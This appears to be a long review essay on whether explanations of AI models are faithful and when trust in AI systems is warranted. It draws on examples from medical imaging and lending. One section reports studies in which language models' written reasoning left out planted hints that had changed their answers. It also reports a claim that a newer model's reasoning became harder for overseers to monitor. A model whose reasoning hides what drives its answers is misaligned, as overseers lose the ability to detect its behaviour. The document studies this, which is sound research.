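The breast MRI study also warns that results depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's diagnosis or the correct one. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, therefore treats deletion and insertion scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as definitive measures. If a vendor publishes a deletion score without these settings, readers learn very little about what the model relies on.

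### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which are heat maps, by changing the model while keeping the image the same. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any map that describes the network. The researchers took trained image networks, including one that recognises objects in photographs, and randomised their weights layer by layer, starting at the output. At each stage, they redrew the maps and measured how similar the new ones were to the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

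Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map with either set of weights, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

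Visual inspection was a poor way to judge whether an explanation was true to the model. In a map made with another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the map's positive and negative values, which mark evidence for and against an answer, no longer matched those in the original map.

Later work has weakened the case against Guided BackProp. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images may have caused its failure. If a picture contains one centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so its map will match the trained network's even if the method works. They built images from two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of the two photographs.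 Guided BackProp then marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test is also too easy to pass, because a map of random noise is different every time and so scores very well. When they instead covered parts of the images, Guided BackProp and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient at identifying the areas that affected the model's score. The two kinds of test therefore rank the same methods differently, and a developer could choose the one that favours their product.

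In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays. Of eight heat-map methods, two failed on images of pneumonia and five on images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). XRAI, the method that located disease best, failed on both, while Guided BackProp passed on both.

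They also compared the maps with boxes marking the true site of the pneumonia. Averaging the boxes from other patients, without using the X-ray itself, gave a better match than seven of the eight methods. This is a serious problem for a doctor who uses a heat map to find the disease. The maps could still be faithful to the model, because if the model relied on the lettering on an X-ray, a map that marks the lettering is right about the model even though it misses the pneumonia.

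Some researchers conclude too much from evidence that an explanation depends on the model. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* found that Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, and concluded that the maps gave reliable insight into the diagnoses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) more cautiously calls checks for this dependence necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the model and still be uninformative. A failed check can reveal more than a passed one. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising only the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps from one method stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.93.

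### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it completely would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

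An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The simple model could then reproduce many of the scores without using the same information.

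Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong. A summary can leave things out and still be true. A heat map, for example, is true if it correctly marks the lettering, even though it doesn't show the network's arithmetic. Not knowing which explanations are wrong is a harder problem, because the tests above mostly compare methods over many images, while a doctor needs to know whether the map in front of her is right.

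For predicting reoffending, Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. In Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. (The figure is about 73% if the mistakes are independent.)

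She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Objections to Rudin's argument

Some of the disagreement is about accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and criticises DARPA's notional graph of the trade-off. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly. But her evidence mainly concerns structured data, such as records with named entries, and she admits that building a good readable model takes expertise and a lot of computation.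 Her proposed law would still allow a hospital to use the network if the best readable model it found after searching missed more pneumonias, so the hospital would have to choose between the two.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text, whose inputs are pixels and single words. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but believes that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One approach compares a new case with stored examples. A doctor could see that part of her patient's X-ray resembles part of an earlier one, but she might misunderstand the comparison if she notices a similar shape where the network measured a similar texture.

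Others accept post-hoc explanations for some purposes. Pinto and Paquette report the view that an approximation can give particular users enough understanding for particular tasks. They reply that an explanation may not always have to be perfectly faithful, but it must be highly faithful to be useful. They add that even readable models need explaining, since someone has to say what the coefficients in an equation mean.

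Coefficients can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from fever and a raised white-cell count, which almost always occur in the same patients. The model could give all the weight to fever, all of it to the cell count, or half to each, and produce nearly identical scores. A doctor who read the first version might wrongly conclude that the cell count is irrelevant to pneumonia, when the model just doesn't use it.

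Caruana and colleagues' 2015 study of pneumonia risk contains the best-known case of this kind. Their additive model associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

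People could see the asthma term and remove it because the model was readable. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. This supports Rudin, but the term stood out only because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could have missed a misleading pattern that matched their expectations, even in a readable model.

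### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain almost any output in ordinary sentences, which is why Bello and colleagues use one at the public level of their framework. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) tested how people receive such text. An algorithm had sorted readings from activity trackers into two groups, which the researchers labelled positive and negative well-being. Fifty-six participants, 39 of them from science and technology fields, used scales from −3 to 3 to rate explanations of why a reading belonged to its group. The explanations were either LIME charts or paragraphs by LLaMA3 8B, a small language model given several worked examples.

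Each person first saw only one kind of explanation. The 31 who read the paragraphs gave them an average of 0.46 for practical qualities such as clarity and efficiency, and the 25 who saw LIME gave it 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. All 56 then saw both kinds side by side and gave the paragraphs 1.00 and LIME −0.16, which was a significant difference. The first comparison is closer to ordinary use, since a patient usually receives only one explanation, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

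Participants rated the experience of reading the paragraphs. They did not have to spot a false explanation or predict how the system would classify another input. Their preference therefore does not show that they understood the system better or that the paragraphs were faithful to it.

In a separate check on 20 readings, Paraschou and colleagues compared the language model's ranking of the inputs with LIME's. The rank correlation was 0.92 when the prompt included several examples and 0.01 when it included none. The text produced without examples had no grammatical errors and scored slightly higher for coherence, so a reader could not tell from its fluency that the ranking was almost unrelated to LIME's. Even the 0.92 shows only agreement with LIME, which was itself explaining a stand-in model trained to reproduce the groups. The rankings also came from the technical part of the response,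 while participants rated the paragraph.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that explanations rated as more plausible by another language model also tended to be more faithful, and that larger models did better. It tested faithfulness by activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values with values from another run and observe the effect. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even if the tendency holds more widely, a doctor could not use it to determine whether a particular convincing explanation was true to the model.

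Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by planting a clue in the input and checking whether it changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined cases where a planted hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

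Newer models have replaced both, but the problem remains. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that an overseer reading it was less able to detect what the model was doing.

Written reasoning that omits a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be accurate. Reasoning that mentions a shortcut can alert a reader to a real fault, so it is worth checking, even though the lack of such a mention proves little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

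### A proposal to grade explanation methods

In November 2026, Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed grading methods on several kinds of evidence. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers, and they applied it to four methods:

- iRF finds stable combinations of inputs in a large set of decision trees.
- CD-T traces how words and internal components contribute to a language model's output.
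- SPEX hides parts of a text to find words that affect the output jointly.
- GCT uses a language model to summarise what a model of brain activity responds to, then tests the summary on people in a brain scanner.

| Tier | What it demands | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and an explanation that is faithful and relevant to the task | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
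| 2 | Review by independent experts, for instance blinded and with decoy results mixed in | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Similar explanations for similar inputs, in terms that all parties understand alike | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4 | Tests on dozens of varied tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | New predictions that later experiments or trials confirm | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

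Yu helped develop all four methods, so the grades illustrate the framework and are not an independent assessment. The expert review at tier 2 usefully supplements the technical tests. In one study of heart disease, biologists judged the gene interactions that iRF had found without knowing which results were decoys, so a plausible story was less likely to sway them.

The top tier does not measure faithfulness. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five gene findings that iRF suggested in the heart study. This is good evidence about genes, but an explanation can lead to a true discovery about the world while misdescribing the model. GCT has a robust grade at tier 5, although Sanchez and Yu warn that its language model may oversimplify or invent things, so that its explanations no longer reflect what the underlying model computed. They place faithfulness in tier 1 but do not prescribe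 a test for it, so a hospital would still have to choose between deletion, randomisation and other methods, whose results can conflict.

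## When trust in an AI system is warranted

Even with a faithful heat map, the doctor has to decide how far to trust the software. Most theories of that decision start from trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) asked why people at work trust some colleagues more than others. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it.

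"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" traces trustworthiness to three factors. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Integrity means following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence means wanting to do that person good for reasons other than personal gain. A colleague can have two of these and lack the third. In the paper's example, a junior employee may hesitate to admit his mistakes to a manager who has great ability and known integrity but no attachment to him, because she might use the information to help the company at his expense.

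Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes employees who bring bad news, an employee can predict the punishment and so keeps quiet.

Software has neither principles nor goodwill. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) therefore matched the three factors (ability, integrity and benevolence) to performance, process and purpose, which Lee and Moray had identified in 1992 as the bases of trust in automation.

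| Between people | For automation | A question about the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does, and how reliably | How often has it been right about pneumonia? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does the score depend on the lungs or on the lettering? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Did they build it for emergency patients or for routine screening? |

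Purpose is the hardest of the three to carry over. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies those of its designers. They also report that trust in a machine can develop in a different order from trust between people, which often starts with evidence of reliability and only later becomes faith. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had high faith in it at the start. A brochure could similarly give a doctor faith in software before the doctor has seen it read an X-ray.

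Trust in a machine depends partly on its predictability. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can correct for a constant error, such as a gauge that always reads two degrees too high.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers still do not agree on what "appropriate" means. Lee and See use three tests, building on 1998 work by Cohen and colleagues. The tests are easiest to follow if the doctor states her trust as the percentage of outputs she expects to be right. The figures below are invented.

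Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. If software reads 80% of X-rays correctly, a doctor who expects 95% trusts it too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in a system's capability. Suppose the hospital replaces software that reads 90% of films correctly with software that reads only 60% correctly. If a doctor's estimate of the software's accuracy falls only from 80% to 75%, her trust has poor resolution, because it fell by 5 points when the accuracy fell by 30.

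Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If the software is better at detecting pneumonia than a collapsed lung, a doctor whose trust has high functional specificity trusts its pneumonia results more. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when the hospital installs a scanner that the software handles badly, and recovers when the vendor fixes the problem.

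A doctor's trust in diagnostic software can match its overall accuracy without matching its accuracy on each condition. If the software is right on 95% of pneumonia X-rays and 65% of collapsed-lung X-rays, and she sees equal numbers of each, it is right on 80% overall. If she expects 80% on both, she is right about the average but trusts the software too little on pneumonia and too much on collapsed lungs.

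People can make such distinctions. Lee and See describe experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But they add that how specific this trust is depends on operators' goals and the information they receive. They also describe a malfunction in the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

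### Risk and the contract

Calibration compares trust with capability at one point, and the two may match by coincidence. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) ask what causes the trust. In their definition, a person trusts a model when she perceives it as trustworthy with respect to some contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. A contract here is any behaviour she expects of the model.

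The definition requires the person who trusts a system to perceive a risk. She must consider some result undesirable and believe that it is possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses a credit score meets both conditions if she knows that the score may be wrong and that the applicant may then default. If she were already certain of the answer, she would not depend on the score, and trust would not be involved.

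This rules out many experiments as studies of trust. Jacovi and colleagues examined ERASER, a collection of language tasks on which researchers test explanations. They used the length of the text as a rough measure of how much a person would need help, and asked whether a mistake would harm anyone. Only two or three of the seven tasks took considerable effort and also had something at stake. One of these was to determine from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had a significant effect.

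Jacovi and colleagues also insist that developers state the contract. The European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, privacy and non-discrimination, each suggest a different contract. A doctor may trust the software to find pneumonia without trusting the vendor's system to keep her patients' X-rays private. The contract also depends on context. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure it would crash on long ones.

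Even "trust that the model is correct" can refer to several contracts. Suppose a lender's model makes the right decision for only half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, who apply in equal numbers. (These figures are invented, but Jacovi and colleagues describe a case of this kind.) Without any change to the model, the loan officer can now follow it for salaried applicants and do the opposite for self-employed ones, and 90% of her decisions will be right.

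A doctor who knows only that a model is right for 95% of patients like hers can trust it to that standard, even if she can't tell which 5% it will get wrong. Jacovi and colleagues therefore take too narrow a view when they conclude that trust in correctness consists in having access to the patterns that separate right outputs from wrong ones, rather than in trust in general performance. Knowing these patterns lets the doctor form more specific contracts, which Lee and See would count as a gain in specificity.

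### How a polished interface produces unwarranted trust

In this theory, a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust in the model is warranted only if this ability causes the trust.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust with an attractive interface. A company with a large budget can pay for both a good screen design and an accurate model, so the two often occur together. A user who trusts the model because of the design may therefore turn out to be right. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if engineers damaged the model and left the screen alone. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy.

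Users may reasonably treat a system's interface design as weak evidence of its quality, since the two are correlated. The design can mislead them when that correlation breaks down, for instance when a new vendor spends its whole budget on the interface.

Trust can therefore be calibrated without being warranted, and it can also be calibrated without evidence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) sets out a philosophical distinction between well-grounded trust, which is roughly the same as calibrated trust, and justified trust, which requires the person to have some indication that the system deserves it. A doctor who happens to trust good software to the right degree, with nothing to go on, has well-grounded trust that isn't justified. If a convincing but falsified test report leads a doctor to trust bad software, that trust is justified but not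 well-grounded.

The causal definition has its own weakness, which is that almost any trust meets it. Formally, trust is warranted if some theoretically possible change in the model's capability would change the trust. Even a doctor who trusts the software only because its display is impressive would trust it less if it gave every patient the same diagnosis. It is more useful to ask how much and how soon trust changes in response to a realistic fault.

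### Trust from reasons and trust from results

Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of warranted trust, one of which, intrinsic trust, comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model reached its output, and the reasoning must match her priors, which are her existing ideas about how to reason well on the task. An explanation that misdescribes the model doesn't give a doctor that understanding, even if she likes the explanation. Understanding the model is also not enough without relevant priors. A patient who has no idea how to diagnose pneumonia can follow every branch of a small decision tree without knowing whether its questions are the right ones.

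Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor for a long history of correct diagnoses, and intrinsic trust to trusting one who cites respectable studies for her claims. They list three sources of extrinsic trust:

- expert opinion, where someone qualified has examined the model's reasoning or behaviour;
- data from actual use, which is realistic but may lack confirmed answers and cannot be arranged to test a particular contract;
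- test sets with known answers, which developers can design for one contract, such as equal accuracy for two racial groups.

Extrinsic trust is warranted only to the extent that the evaluation behind it is sound. The test cases must resemble those the user will meet, their labels must be correct, conditions must not have changed much since the evaluation, and the measure must capture the contract. The last requirement is hard to meet for fairness because each formal measure covers only part of what people mean by fairness, and no model can satisfy all the measures.

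Expert endorsement can become outdated when a model changes. If an update makes X-ray software worse, the regulator's label on the screen stays the same, and a doctor who relies on that label may trust the software as much as before. Her trust remains warranted only if someone repeats the assessment and withdraws the label if the software fails it.

Intrinsic trust has a different weakness, because reasoning that matches a doctor's priors can still be wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may barely glance at the heat map, although a highlighted patch over the lettering would be just as important.

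### When an explanation should lower trust

If the aim is warranted trust, an explanation may succeed by reducing trust. Jacovi and colleagues accordingly describe three purposes for explainable AI: to make a model more trustworthy by exposing signals that the user needs, to increase trust in a trustworthy model, or to increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. Each change should concern a stated contract.

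Distrust, in this account, is more than a lack of trust. A doctor who has never heard of the software neither trusts nor distrusts it. A doctor who has seen the heat map mark the lettering believes the software may fail and declines to accept the risk. Her distrust is warranted if the fault in the software caused it. It can also be limited to one contract, so she ignores the software on films with lettering but continues to use it on others.

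Some psychologists go further and treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can have high levels of both. Visser and colleagues think this could help explain how people avoid overtrust. Lowering a doctor's general trust in the software would make her reject more wrong outputs, but also more right ones. She needs to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on a particular output. She could then use the software every day and still check the edges of each film. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that empirical work on the two-dimensional view is scarce.

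### A three-step test

Asking doctors whether they trust the software cannot reveal whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that follows from their definition:

1. Measure users' trust.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The more trust changes as a result, the more of it was warranted.

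The following ratings are invented. Two groups of doctors read past films with the same model, one using interface A and the other interface B, and rate their trust in the model from 1 to 7. The researchers then lower the model's accuracy from 90% to 65% without telling the doctors, who read more films and rate their trust again.

| Interface | Mean trust before | Mean trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
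| A | 5.5 | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 5.4 | 3.6 | −1.8 |

Before the model began to miss far more cases, a survey would have shown almost equal trust in the two interfaces, with A slightly ahead. But the trust of the doctors using A hardly fell when the misses increased, so most of it must have come from something other than the model's performance, such as the design of the screen. Trust in B is better warranted because it fell nine times as far. Perhaps B displays the confirmed diagnosis after each case, or its explanations make the new errors visible.

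Doctors might lower their ratings because they are tired, so the test needs comparison groups for whom the model stays the same. If trust in B fell by 0.5 points in such a group, the degraded model would account for only 1.3 points of the original fall. The size of the change also depends on how badly the researchers degrade the model, so two interfaces are comparable only under the same degradation. A further experiment could alter the screen without changing the model, and any resulting change in trust would be unwarranted.

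A large fall in trust also does not show that trust has reached the right level. A rating of 3.6 has no obvious equivalent in accuracy, and the doctors using B may now trust the model too little. In Lee and See's terms, the test measures something close to resolution but does not measure calibration. Jacovi and colleagues themselves call methods for evaluating warranted trust underdeveloped.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

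Some philosophers would reject the question of whether trust in an AI system is warranted, because they think people can rely on machines but not trust them. They use "reliance" to mean counting on something to behave in a certain way, whereas research on AI-assisted decisions, such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), uses it for what a person does with a system's advice.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) gives the example of Stan, a burglar who relies on Jane to keep to her usual pattern but does not trust her. For the political theorist Russell Hardin, trust also requires a belief that the other person's interests include one's own. The philosopher Annette Baier held that trust depends on the other person's goodwill rather than their dependable habits. Karen Jones, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), added an expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought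 that someone is counting on them. The X-ray software cannot be moved by that thought, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trusting an artifact is therefore a category mistake. It also warns that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to think of software as human.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people attribute intentions to AI systems and so can feel betrayed by them, as they would not by a stool that collapses. This helps to explain why a doctor's attitude to AI software resembles trust, but attributing intentions to the software does not give it any goodwill. The argument also implies, oddly, that if a designer persuaded the doctor that the software was only a tool, her trust would become mere reliance, even though the risk to her patient and her reasons for accepting that risk would be the same.

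Another reply is that people who trust a machine are trusting the people behind it, whose intentions, Lee and See thought, the machine embodies. A patient, for example, can sensibly expect goodwill from a hospital. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, find both trust in AI systems and trust in the people behind them in the literature. Trust in an AI system is not just trust in its developers, but it depends at least partly on how trustworthy the organisation behind the system seems. People can also trust the laws and sanctions that constrain that organisation. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in developers out of their theory because they regard it as trust between people.

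The dispute matters for blame, since a vendor can betray a doctor in a way that its software cannot. It matters less for the three-step test, because whether the doctor's attitude changes when the software's performance declines doesn't depend on what philosophers call that attitude.

### Whether reliability is enough

If a long record of correct results can warrant trust, an explanation may be unnecessary. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a position of this kind for computer simulations, which are often too complex for anyone to follow. They call it computational reliabilism. It adapts a general theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. A scientist may therefore trust a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence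 that it is:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results survive changes in the model's assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the idea to algorithms in general. It contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output. The transparency view relies on access to the algorithm's inner workings, while computational reliabilism relies on outside indicators of reliability, such as sound methods, performance measures and expert competence. The paper considers an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. It argues that on the transparency view, access to the workings would justify believing the classification. Under computational reliabilism,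 the algorithm would count as unreliable, so no one would have grounds to believe its output. Defenders of transparency could answer that a person who understood the workings might see that they were unsound, but someone can understand how an algorithm works without knowing whether it works well.

The position resembles extrinsic trust and has the same limits. How reliable the X-ray software is depends on which process one considers. It might be right for 90% of all films, 95% of adults' films and 60% of films from one portable scanner, and the doctor needs the figure that applies to her patient. Tests on films from the hospital that supplied the training data could also miss the problem with the lettering, because the lettering would predict pneumonia there too. Tests at other hospitals or a single faithful heat map could reveal it.

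Reliability can warrant a doctor's trust in software without an explanation, provided that the software has been tested under the relevant conditions. Explanations are most useful for conditions those tests did not cover, because they can suggest what to test next. A patient who wants to contest a decision has a separate claim to reasons, which high accuracy does not satisfy.

### Whether users know what good reasoning looks like

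Intrinsic trust requires priors that many users may not have. A loan applicant can read that her score depended on the ratio of her debts to her credit limit without knowing whether a sound model would use that ratio. Knowles and colleagues add that explanations can take an unreasonable amount of time and energy, and that even motivated people may be unable to understand or use them. People's priors can also differ from developers' criteria. For example, lay ideas of fairness do not always match the statistical definitions.

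Jacovi and colleagues concede that a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust in a model for a task that demands complex expert knowledge, however simple the model is. But some useful priors require little expertise. Their example is that a text classifier should not base its decisions on the number of commas. Similarly, a patient who cannot read an X-ray knows that the lettering at its edge should not affect her diagnosis. Such priors can expose a bad reason but do not establish that the remaining reasons are good, so they support warranted distrust better than warranted trust.

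Experts' knowledge is also limited. If a network found a sign of pneumonia that no radiologist had noticed, a faithful explanation would not match any expert's idea of good reasoning, and a careful doctor might reject a correct output. But the same explanation could equally mean that the network had relied on an incidental feature of the scanner. The doctor could distinguish between these possibilities only with results from new patients, preferably at other hospitals.

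## How users judge trustworthiness from what they are shown

A doctor who uses software to read X-rays cannot observe how trustworthy it is. Even the vendor has tested it on far fewer films than it will eventually read, so nobody knows exactly how often it will be right. The doctor has to infer the software's trustworthiness from trustworthiness cues. Some of these cues are closely related to the software's quality and others are unrelated to it, and a busy doctor may not tell them apart.

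### The MATCH model

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that work on trustworthy AI has focused on the systems and neglected how people judge them. Their model of this process, MATCH, runs from the AI model's attributes, through the cues the system presents, to the user's judgement.

The attributes fall into three groups, which correspond to Lee and See's performance, purpose and process. Ability covers accuracy, whether the model works equally well for different groups of people, and whether it handles unfamiliar data. Intention benevolence concerns the developers' intentions, such as what they built the model for and whether they meant to protect users' privacy. Process integrity means that the model reaches its outputs in a way that suits the user's goal, without flawed logic such as relying on the lettering.

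Users see only cues to these attributes. The software's accuracy on all its future patients is an attribute, while "94% accurate" in a brochure is a cue, which the vendor calculated from a limited set of test films. Liao and Sundar sort cues by the part of the system that carries them:

- the output, such as a diagnosis that the user can compare with her own opinion;
- transparency features, such as accuracy figures, explanations, documentation and audit results;
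- interaction, such as the look of the screen, a chatbot that asks the questions, adjustable settings and other users' comments.

They treat transparency as a means of judging a system, not as a reason to trust it.

Users then process the cues in one of two ways. In systematic processing, a doctor reads the accuracy figures, asks which patients they came from and compares them with her own record. In heuristic processing, she applies a rule of thumb, such as "a regulator approved it, so it must be safe" or "machines make fewer mistakes than people". Psychologists have long found that people use such rules when they lack the ability or motivation to analyse the information. Ability depends on time and attention as well as knowledge, so an expert at the end of a night shift may judge software much as a layperson would. Rules of thumb are often right, and people need them, but they can also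 rely on superficial cues. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of how 2,500 people judged websites, in which design was the cue mentioned most often.

### A patient and a doctor use the same app

Liao and Sundar illustrate MATCH with HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and sends it to the patient's doctor to verify. They imagine two typical users. Eric is a patient who needs a diagnosis a few times a year, enjoys new technology and has no expertise in medicine or AI. Jessie is a primary care doctor who knows a little about AI and is usually cautious about it. For each cue, Liao and Sundar estimate how likely the user's trust is to match the quality the cue is about.

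| Cue | Eric, the patient | Jessie, the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested diagnosis | Low: he may assume that machines are reliable, or trust the app because it agrees with his guess | High: she can make her own diagnosis and compare |
| Accuracy and fairness figures | Medium: he is not used to such figures | Medium: nor is she |
| An explanation listing the main symptoms | Low: he may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of ability | High: she can check the medical reasoning |
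| Documentation and a review board's certificate | High: a summary supports a sensible rule about authority | High: she is likely to read the details |
| Choice over which personal data to provide | Medium to high: he can try it and see what changes | Medium: she may take it as a sign of good intentions |
| Doctors' ratings of past diagnoses | High: he follows people who know more | May not apply, since she writes them |

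The same explanation can therefore help Jessie and mislead Eric. Liao and Sundar advise the app's makers to show Eric an explanation only in a form that users like him have been shown to understand. They also suggest listing several possible diagnoses and indicating the uncertainty, so that he doesn't treat the top one as settled, but they warn that people like Eric may misread the uncertainty too.

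These ratings are reasoned guesses, which Liao and Sundar recommend checking by watching real users think aloud. Some look optimistic. Jessie can check the medical reasoning in an explanation, but her high rating assumes that the explanation is faithful. The certificate comes from the company's own review board, so it is weaker evidence than one from an outside body. The doctors' ratings help Eric only if the doctors judge well. If Jessie praises the app because it recognises colds, Eric may wrongly trust it about chest pain.

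### What makes a cue warranted

Liao and Sundar call a trustworthiness cue warranted if it is truthful, relevant and calibrated. A cue is truthful if the maker uses it without intending to deceive. It is relevant if it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind the model or the integrity of its process. It is calibrated if it leads its intended audience to a judgement that matches the attribute. HealthChecker's sleek design and chatbot are not relevant in this sense. The makers may still want them for other reasons, so Liao and Sundar suggest making them less prominent while a new user is forming an opinion, or even reminding users that the design came from a template.

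A cue can be true and relevant but still mislead. Suppose an app correctly identifies 95% of people who have a disease and 95% of people who don't, and 20 of its 1,000 users have the disease. It will flag 19 of those 20 users and 49 of the 980 who don't have it. A user who reads "95% accurate" and then sees a positive result may think she is almost certainly ill, but only 19 of the 68 users who test positive (28%) are. The maker could fix this by stating how often a positive result is right.

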